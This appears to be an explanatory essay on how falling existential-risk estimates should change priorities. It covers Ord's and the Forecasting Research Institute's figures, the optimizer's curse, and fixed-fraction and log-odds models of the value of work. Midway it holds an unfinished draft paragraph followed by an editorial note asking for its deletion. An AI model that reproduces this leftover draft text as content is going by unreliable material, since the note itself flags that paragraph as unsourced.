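# How Existential Risk Estimates Should Affect Motivation and Priorities

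## What existential risk estimates are and what decisions they inform

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. One example short of extinction is a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, which Maheshwari gives in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The philosopher William MacAskill adds permanent disempowerment, in which people live on without control of their future. In *Better Futures* (2025), he defines an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value this century. A disaster must be extremely severe to qualify. Covid-19 was the biggest pandemic in a hundred years, but it was not an existential risk, as Ord points out in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024.

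An existential risk estimate is the probability that a person or group assigns to an existential catastrophe within a stated period. When the cause is artificial intelligence, the estimate is informally called p(doom), and people often quote theirs without a date or definition. Estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who believes the probability is effectively zero. Some people choose careers, research topics and donations partly based on their own estimate, and when it falls, they have to work out what else should change.

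### A degree of belief

An existential risk estimate is the degree to which someone believes an existential catastrophe will happen, after weighing arguments, analogies and whatever partial data exist. It cannot be a measured frequency, like an insurer's count of last year's house fires, because humanity has never gone extinct.

Such a belief is almost impossible to check. If humanity is still alive in 2100, the person who said 1% and the person who said one in a million will both look right. Ezra Karger, an economist and a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Weather forecasters can correct themselves because they learn within a day whether it rained. Feedback on existential risk forecasts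 is much slower, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives this as one reason why ordinary forecasting contests suit the subject badly.

Karger argues that the numbers are worth writing down anyway because decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts. A legislature that holds hearings on the dangers of AI has assumed the danger is above zero and large enough to matter. Once somebody states a figure, other people can at least say whether their own is higher or lower, and why.

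### The published estimates

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are probably the ones that people cite most. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of *The Precipice*, reports, and he gave a separate figure for each large risk. In the 2024 talk he declined to issue new ones. He had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought that none had moved far. (With rounding that coarse, a risk could fall by a third and leave the printed figure where it was.)

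Ord did say whether he thought some of the risks had risen or fallen. He lowered climate risk for two reasons. Emissions now seem likely to follow a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, which Ord credits partly to efforts to reduce them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That change came from research showing that the extreme outcomes had been less likely all along, not from efforts to reduce the risk. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

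The other main figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the headline medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament it ran in 2022. The institute now also runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who forecast the progress and effects of AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel works, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives its newest figures on catastrophe.

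| Who | When | Period | What counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | All causes 1 in 6; AI 1 in 10; pandemics 1 in 30; nuclear war 1 in 1,000; climate change 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord, reassessment | February 2024 | As in 2020 | Existential catastrophe | No new figures: climate lower, nuclear higher, pandemics and AI mixed |
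| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament experts | June–October 2022 | By 2100 | Human extinction | All causes 6%; AI 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | By 2100 | Human extinction | All causes 1%; AI 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament experts | June–October 2022 | By 2100 | At least 10% of people die within five years | All causes 20%; AI 12% |
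| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | By 2100 | At least 10% of people die within five years | All causes 9%; AI 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, panel experts | May–June 2026 | By 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid. All causes: 15% if rapid |

The estimates in these rows cover different outcomes. Ord's one in six includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and other permanent losses, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the superforecasters' 1% for extinction alone. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be the worst in history but would still leave more than seven billion people alive.

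The 2026 figures are also conditional. The 2% figure assumes a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and the 10% figure assumes a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Neither is the experts' overall forecast, which would also require the probability of each scenario. Someone who adopted the panel's medians could see their estimate fall from 10% to 2% after changing their mind only about the speed of AI progress, without learning anything new about safety.

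### What four months of argument changed

The tournament remains the most careful attempt to find out whether informed people can reach a shared estimate through argument. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. The superforecasters had proved unusually accurate on short-run questions, such as who would win a foreign election, in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or related subjects.

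Before the forecasting began, the organisers spent about six months on definitions, because they had found earlier writers using "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Each participant first made a private forecast. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers combined superforecaster teams with expert teams for a second revision, then had each team read other teams' forecasts before a final one. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and those whose explanations and comments won their teammates' votes received cash prizes. The economist Matt Clancy, who draws on the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), reports that people typically spent dozens of hours taking part.

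The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about nearly every risk that humans might cause. They put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.07%. But both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, the one danger with a long physical record to count from, so the experts don't simply inflate every small probability. The groups also differed little about how capable AI would become. The experts expected an advanced system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed about what would follow, including whether regulation and human caution would keep such systems in check.

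Discussion did little to close the gap. On extinction from AI by 2100, the AI experts went from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the difference in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger warns against reading much into even that change, since news during those months may have moved the experts more than any argument did. Some discussions stalled at the start because an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

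Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the result would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due in their lifetime. The near-term questions have not shown which group deserves more trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

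A smaller follow-up study went further. The institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical [hmm].

*(Drafting slip: please delete the unfinished paragraph just above, which begins "A smaller follow-up study". Its even split between the two camps has no source. The text continues here.)*

In a smaller follow-up study, the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups hardly converged, although Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end. The organisers also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might resolve the disagreement. Learning the answer to the best one they found would be expected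 to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

### From a probability to a decision

People who want to act on an estimate need a way to combine it with what is at stake. The usual way is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Expected deaths are the same sum with the number of deaths in place of value.

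In an invented example, a famous risk has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and an obscure one has a 0.5% chance. The expected deaths are 800 million and 40 million. Thousands of people already work on the famous risk, and another £10 million would remove one ten-thousandth of it, preventing 80,000 expected deaths. Only a dozen people work on the obscure risk, and the same £10 million would remove one two-hundredth of it, preventing 200,000 expected deaths. The money would therefore do more good if spent on the obscure risk, even though that risk is twenty times smaller.

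Those last two figures, 80,000 and 200,000, are marginal values, meaning the good done by one more unit of work or money, given what people are already doing. Tractability is how much of a problem an extra unit of effort removes, here one ten-thousandth against one two-hundredth. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives. It matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the easiest opportunities, but people may also neglect a problem because nothing works on it. MacAskill thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives is a larger and more neglected problem than survival itself. He is unsure how tractable it is, so he does not rank it higher.

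An estimate might change three things, and each can change without the others. One is priority, the share of effort or money a problem should get compared with other problems. A problem's priority can rise even when its risk stays the same. Ord recounts how the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding that work. Even if the risk of nuclear war had not changed, the case for another donor to fund it would have become stronger.

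Urgency is how much worse it is to do the work later rather than now. In the follow-up study, the two camps' risk estimates for this century differed 250-fold. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including the death of half of humanity, the worried camp said 40% and the sceptics 30%. The broader definition explains some of that agreement, so the two comparisons are not strictly alike. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about timing, and a sceptic who expects the danger later could think the problem very important but see little reason to hurry.

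Motivation is what moves a person to do the work and keep doing it, and it only loosely follows the calculated value of that work. Ord observes that Covid-19 made a civilisation-wide disaster far easier to imagine, yet British and American spending on defences against the next pandemic was disappointingly weak. A researcher whose risk estimate has dropped may calculate that her project is still the best use of her time, but no longer feel the dread that used to motivate her.

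Some decisions do not depend on the exact figure. Karger advises running the calculation with the experts' number and again with the superforecasters'. If 3% and 0.3% lead to the same choice, it can be made without resolving the dispute between them. If they lead to different choices, as happened when Clancy tried to weigh the benefits of faster science against its dangers, the conclusion deserves less confidence.

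The same problem arises when one person's estimate falls from 20% to 2% and they have to decide what, if anything, to do differently. With eight billion people alive today, the expected deaths among them fall from 1.6 billion to 160 million, which is far fewer but still a very large number. Neither total shows how many of those deaths another year of work would prevent, or whether the work could wait.

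## Checking what a lower estimate means before acting on it

When a person's estimate falls from 20% to 2%, she may have learned that the danger is smaller than she thought. Or she may have unknowingly answered a different question the second time, or trusted a mistaken argument. To find out, she has to check how she arrived at each number.

### Same period, same outcome, same conditions

An estimate can be lower simply because it covers fewer years. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) reports that the median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. Spread over the years they cover, all three figures imply a fairly steady risk of roughly 0.02% to 0.04% a year, but someone who read the 2100 figure last month and the 2030 figure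 today might think the risk had collapsed.

A risk estimate with a fixed end date also falls as the date approaches, because fewer years remain. Someone who believes the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% every year should estimate the chance of one by 2100 at about 7% if asked in 2026 and about 5% if asked in 2050, even though the annual risk hasn't changed.

Estimates can also cover different outcomes. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisation collapsing at one in two, three times Ord's one in six. Ord explains in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* that Rees's estimate includes collapses from which people might recover, while his own does not.

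Even participants in a study can misremember its definition. One forecaster in the institute's follow-up study on AI later recalled the question as being about literal extinction. It also covered an unrecoverable collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year. He put his p(doom) at 20–30% and literal extinction below 5%. Much of the difference came from futures in which people survive but lose control to AI, most of which the study's definition excludes.

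People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat an estimate. One forecasting group gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. If there were a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, the unconditional estimate would be 22.5%.

### Risk with and without further work

An unconditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen, so it takes into account whatever prevention work the forecaster expects. In an online forum thread of AI forecasts, one contributor put the chance of extinction from advanced AI at 40%, but said it would be 60% if the existing alignment community (the people trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) stopped working.

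He first wrote 70% for the second figure, then lowered it to 60% because he was imagining only the current community stopping, and other people might still take up the problem. The probability of catastrophe if nobody made any further effort to prevent it would presumably be higher than 60%.

If everyone in the alignment community found the 40% lower than they had feared and left for other work, the risk would rise to 60% by the forecaster's own estimate. He said 40% only because he expected them to keep working, so they cannot use his figure as a reason to stop. Similarly, a patient whose risk of a stroke is low because he takes blood pressure tablets still needs the tablets. One researcher could fairly say that her own departure would barely change the 40%, but most of her colleagues could say the same, and the risk would rise to 60% if they all left.

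An estimate can also fall because people's work is reducing the risk. Another contributor to the thread had lowered his from about two-thirds to about a half because the big AI projects had safety teams that he thought were doing really good work. If those teams disbanded, he would have reason to raise it again. Ord lowered his estimate of climate risk partly because of better research, which would still hold if everyone gave up, and partly because of emissions cuts, which people have to keep up.

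It is therefore useful to ask a forecaster what her risk estimate would be if the work in question stopped. Without her answer, readers know how worried she is but can't tell how much she thinks the work matters.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Very low estimates usually come from an argument or a calculation, and either can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. An analyst who arrives at one in a billion has found the probability of disaster *if her argument is sound*. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total chance of disaster is the chance that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the chance that X happens and the argument is unsound. Each of those is the probability of the case multiplied by the probability of disaster in that case. With P(X|A)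 standing for the probability of X given A, this gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The chance of disaster with a sound argument is just under one in a billion, and the chance of disaster with a flawed one is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times her estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she made a mistake.

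The chance that an analysis is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. Ord and colleagues also distinguish between errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software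 used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their main test case. Physicists had calculated that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by making "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the physicists' argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had calculated.

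The physicists' argument was flawed. They had treated the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. The corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so this mistake had not led the physicists to understate the risk.

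*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings is more persuasive because it gives three arguments for safety. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made any dangerous ones on Earth, which has survived. If they can lose their charge and could consume the Earth quickly, cosmic rays should have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a billion. They share some physics, so they are not fully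 independent, but adding a second and third argument still helps far more than claiming a smaller probability from the first.

A possible flaw in an argument doesn't make every tiny risk serious. It raises the estimate only if disaster is more likely when the argument fails. In a lottery example from *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an observer who thinks Bob will almost certainly lose might be wrong about how the lottery works, perhaps because someone has fixed it. But the observer has no more reason to think it was fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so the estimate of Bob's chances doesn't change. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Without a plausible way for this to cause disaster, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

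### Overestimates at the top of a ranking

High estimates have a different problem, called the optimizer's curse. Whoever picks the highest of several uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. For example, a researcher might compare two threats whose true extinction probabilities are 0.25% and 1%. If she estimates them at 2% and 1.1%, her error will lead her to rank the lesser threat first. Sensible bidders at auctions allow for the curse by offering less than they think an item is worth, because winning is a sign that everyone else valued it lower.

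*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, by the blogger titotal (2026), gives this example and also simulates the effect. Each run has 100 threats, whose true probabilities are at least one in ten million and follow a power law in which threats ten times as dangerous are about ten times as rare. The simulation produces each estimate by multiplying the true probability by a random error, and about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 100. Over several thousand runs, the threat with the highest estimate was overestimated by a median factor of 60,000. In one run, that threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.

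The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Under that power law, nine threats in ten have a true probability below one in a million, and there is only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that any of the hundred reaches 1%. An estimate of several per cent is therefore almost certain to be a huge overestimate, whatever the researcher's reasons for it. A commenter, dan.pandori, similarly objected that the assumed true risks vary too little and the errors too much, and that those two choices explain the result. In reply, titotal widened the spread of true risks and reduced the errors, but the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. The overestimate disappears when there are few threats, small errors, a very wide spread of true risks and a general bias towards optimism.

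Another reader, Jack_S, objected that nobody in the simulation learns from evidence, and that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone ranked it. On titotal's account, an early overestimate could have spread through a small community whose members influenced one another. The simulation can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't model people arguing or investigating.

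The usual statistical remedy is to move each estimate towards that of a typical threat, and to move it further when the estimates are less reliable. In an invented example, a typical threat has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a researcher estimates that a particular threat has a probability of 1 in 10. The gap is a factor of a thousand, or three factors of ten on a logarithmic scale. The share of the gap to keep is s² ÷ (s² + e²), where s is the spread of true risks and e is the typical size of the errors, both measured in factors of ten. If s and e are equal, she keeps half the gap and her estimate falls to about 1 in 300. If the errors are twice as large as the spread, she keeps a fifth and it falls to about 1 in 2,500. Nobody has measured either quantity for existential risks, so nobody should simply apply a correction of a factor of 50,000.

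Comparisons between risks may need more correction than any single figure. In titotal's model, half the threats were "speculative", with errors of around a factor of 100, and half were "grounded", with errors of around a factor of 10. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, and titotal suggests that someone who thought the AI estimate was much less certain than the nuclear one could reasonably rank nuclear war higher. But MaxReith, a third reader, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally unreliable, the top-ranked threat is still the best guess at the largest one.

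The curse also applies in reverse, so a worried person who reads ten estimates and adopts the lowest has probably picked one that is too low.

### One author's three estimates

Corrections of this kind can change an estimate more than the underlying argument does. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), published on 12 June 2025, bases its calculation on a list of claims by the podcast host Liron Shapira. Each claim, if true, would be a reason not to expect AI to doom humanity. Robins gave most of them a probability and combined the results. By 23 June he had revised the estimate in the post and its title to 3.38%. On 6 August 2026, he published a new post with an estimate of 17.42%.

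| Version | Argument alone | Adjustment | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.63% | Multiply by 0.09 | 2.76% |
| 23 June 2025 | About 37.5% | Multiply by 0.09 | 3.38% |
| 6 August 2026 | 42.22% | 60% weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

Robins's 42.22% estimate combines two routes to a bad outcome. He thinks there is a 94% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives on the timescale he considers. If it does, he gives a 50.5% chance that it tries to take over and that attempts to align it have failed. He expects humans to fail to stop it in 70% of those cases, and the AI almost never to spare them, which gives 35%. In the other 49.5% of cases, the AI is not hostile, but he still expects things to end badly 20% of the time, which adds 9.9%. The two routes total 44.9%, and multiplying by the 94% gives his estimate.

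In 2025, he reduced his result for three reasons. Past predictions of doom had all failed (multiply by 0.75), superforecasters were unworried (0.2), and AI developers and officials were carrying on as if things were fine (0.6). The product is 0.09. He called these numbers Bayes factors, which measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another, but he multiplied the probability by them when he should have multiplied the odds. Under his method, even someone certain of doom would end up at 9%. Applied to the odds, the same factors would have turned 37.5% into about 5%. The superforecaster factor was also weak because it relied on the 0.12% average of the sceptics in the follow-up study, whom the organisers had recruited for their scepticism.

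By 2026, Robins had dropped two of the factors. He now thought that failed prophecies by cranks and zealots were a poor comparison for warnings from leading scientists, and that developers might press on despite believing in the danger. Many were also open about that belief, and in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow the pace of AI development. He kept some weight on the superforecasters but trusted them less, partly because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

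Robins says that most of the increase in his estimate came from the adjustment, though a reader who saw only the headline figures might think that a year of news about AI had made doom five times as likely. Changing only the argument would have raised his estimate from 3.38% to 3.8%, while changing only the adjustment would have raised it to about 15.5%. He also calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". A weight of 80% would have given about 9%, and 40% about 26%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the weight still at 60%, would have given about 5%.

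### How far to move

Robins wished for an established rule for updating on someone he only partly trusts. The formula from Ord and colleagues supplies one for a common case, in which a person meets an argument for a new number and would go back to her old estimate if the argument failed:

updated estimate = trust × new number + (1 − trust) × old estimate

Here "trust" is the probability that the argument for the new number is sound, and both numbers must refer to the same question. If the person who had believed 20% meets an argument for 2%, her new estimate should be 11% if her trust is 50%, and 3.8% if it is 90%. To get down to 3%, she would have to be about 94% sure of the argument. Ord and colleagues thought that a possible flaw would hardly matter for moderate estimates, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%, but they were considering cases where disaster is unlikely even if the argument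 fails. She would return to 20% if the argument failed, so a possible flaw affects her estimate much more.

Averaging the percentages directly makes sense here because the weights are probabilities that one view or the other is right. It works less well for two forecasters with separate evidence, since both may have valid evidence.

If she has found a specific mistake in her old reasoning, 20% is no longer her fallback and she can move further from it. If the new number comes with no argument, or from people repeating a figure she has already taken into account, she should hardly change her estimate. Deciding beforehand what would count as a good reason also helps. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes 75 forecasting questions that 21 AI experts and three superforecasters helped to produce, whose answers would significantly change their views on AI risk. Someone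 with a short list of developments that would change her own view can check whether any of them have happened. She should trust an argument for 2% as much as an equally good argument for 40%.

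## Calculating how the value of further work changes when the estimate falls

When a person's estimate falls from 20% to 2%, those two numbers don't tell her how much less her work is worth. To find out, she has to compare the probability of catastrophe if she does the work with the probability if she doesn't:

value of the work = (risk if she doesn't do it − risk if she does) × value of avoiding the catastrophe

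For the rest of this section, we assume that the value of avoiding the catastrophe is the lives of the eight billion people alive today, so only the difference in brackets can change. That difference may shrink, stay the same or grow when the estimate falls, depending on how the work lowers the risk.

### Three models of how work lowers a risk

The simplest assumption is that a piece of work removes a fixed fraction of the risk. If p is the probability of catastrophe and f is the fraction, the work lowers the probability by f × p, so its value falls in proportion to the risk. This assumption suits a safeguard that stops a set share of the disasters that reach it. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, describes a version by the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues, in which a disaster causes extinction only if it begins, spreads and then kills the survivors.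 The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of those steps, so halving any one of them halves the total.

Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 20% chance of escaping, a 50% chance of spreading worldwide if it escapes, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it spreads. The risk of extinction is then 1%, and shelters that halved the chance of it killing everyone would reduce that risk by 0.5 percentage points. If biologists found that the chance of escape was only 2%, the same shelters would reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points.

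Other work removes a fixed number of percentage points, so its value does not depend on the level of risk. This can happen when the estimate falls because a different route to disaster has become less likely. Someone's 10% estimate might consist of 9 points from a certain kind of accident and 1 point from a deliberate attack. If engineers show that the accident can't happen, the estimate falls to about 1%, but a project that prevents a quarter of attacks still removes a quarter of a point. The reduction can't exceed the total risk, so no project can remove two points from a 1% risk.

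The log-odds model suits an effort that succeeds only if it clears a bar of unknown height. An extra hour of revision does most for a student on the borderline, and little for one who is sure to pass or sure to fail. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe, so they are 9 to 1 when the risk is 10% and 1 to 9 when it is 90%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. Work that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. Writing L for the log-odds of survival:

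L = ln((1 − p) ÷ p), so p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^L), and the slope of p against L is −p(1 − p)

Adding a small amount d to the log-odds of avoiding an existential catastrophe lowers the risk p by about d × p(1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows what this means for a nearly hopeless project. An investor hopes that some good advice could raise a badly led drone company's chance of building secure software from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that the odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1, and that the advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which is still almost no chance at all. If the company had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement would have taken it to about 47%.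 (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, later used the same unit to measure what he called "dignity".)

Two researchers can also agree on how much a breakthrough lowers the odds of catastrophe but disagree about its value. If it halves the odds, a pessimist's probability estimate falls from 99% to 98% and an optimist's falls from 20% to 11%. The optimist therefore thinks it has removed about nine times as much risk as the pessimist does.

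The table applies all three models to an invented example in which one more person spends her career on a problem. When the risk is 10%, her career lowers it by 10 in a million, which prevents 80,000 expected deaths. The other rows show how many expected deaths the same career would prevent at other levels of risk.

| Risk | p(1 − p) | Fixed fraction | Fixed points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
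| 90% | 0.09 | 720,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 400,000 | 80,000 | 222,000 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 8,800 |

Whether the value of further work rises or falls can depend on the model. When the estimate falls from 90% to 50%, the value of the career drops by almost half if it removes a fixed fraction of the risk, but nearly triples if it shifts the log-odds. A pessimist who had given up because disaster seemed almost certain might therefore have good reason to start work again after learning that the chance was only 50%. A fall from 10% to 1% cuts the value tenfold in the fixed-fraction model, about ninefold in the log-odds model and not at all in the third.

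At low levels of risk, 1 − p is close to 1, so the fixed-fraction and log-odds models give nearly the same answer. For the person whose estimate fell from 20% to 2%, the value of further work drops tenfold under the fixed-fraction model and eightfold under the log-odds model, so she has little reason to spend time choosing between them. She would do better to ask whether the good news was about the danger she works on or a different one. Between 30% and 70%, p(1 − p) only varies from 0.21 to 0.25, so the log-odds model behaves almost like the fixed-points model.

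None of these curves comes from data on existential risks. Howes attributes the popularity of log-odds mostly to mathematical convenience, which is not evidence that they describe the world accurately. If uncertainty about the height of the bar followed a normal distribution, a fall from 10% to 1% would cut the value of further work by a factor of between six and seven. The ninefold figure is therefore a rough guide, though the general pattern would be the same.

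### Logarithmic returns to effort

The example assumed that one career lowers a 10% risk by 10 in a million. The real figure depends heavily on how much work other people have already done.

Cotton-Barratt considers the extreme case in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. Nuclear fusion and unproved mathematical conjectures are problems of this kind, while giving every child a laptop is not, because people can estimate what it would cost. If the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, then:

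chance of success by the time total effort reaches z = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose that a problem could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 person-years. Going from 100 to 200 person-years adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. If people have already spent z person-years without success, the next person-year solves the problem with a probability of about 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z)), where y is the upper end of the range. That is about 1 in 4,600 after 1,000 person-years and 1 in 23,000 after 10,000.

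The formula assumes that the problem can be solved. If there is only a 25% chance that it can, the value of trying is a quarter as large. The formula also fails when people know something the model leaves out, such as a slow but certain method that limits how difficult the problem can be.

Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic across a whole field too, because some problems are much easier than others and people solve the easy and rewarding ones first. If so, a field whose resources grow exponentially should progress at a steady pace. For example, the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed fairly constant despite exponentially rising spending. He expects the rule to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower.

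The theory is weaker than the examples. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that explanations based on "low-hanging fruit" largely assume their conclusion, because they start by supposing that opportunities differ enormously in quality. Mathematics offers some independent support. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. But conjectures are a convenient case, because everyone can tell when someone has proved one, while nobody can count averted extinctions.

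Logarithmic returns describe how the benefit grows with effort, and they can be combined with any of the three models. *Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* combines them with fixed points. It assumes that an ideal AI safety workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with having no workforce, and that 350 people do the work now. One more career then averts 49 microdooms, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of such a catastrophe. The result is the same whether someone puts the risk at 70% or 25%, because the calculation doesn't use the total risk. It doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk at 2%, since there aren't 20 points to remove. If she thought the ideal workforce could remove one point, the result would be about 2.5 microdooms.

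A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* instead combined logarithmic returns with a fixed fraction, suggesting that doubling all the effort so far might remove 5–10% of the risk. The post had divided the community's expected effect by the number of people in it. The commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, and that one more person should expect to add less than that, because 500 people would probably achieve much more than half of what 1,000 would.

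The career in the table fits this suggestion. If the field has already received 1,000 careers of work and each doubling of that work removes 7% of the risk, one more career removes about 0.01% of it. At a risk of 10%, that is a reduction of 10 in a million.

### Why the estimate fell

Two people who both lowered their risk estimate from 10% to 1% may have reason to value further work very differently because they learned different things.

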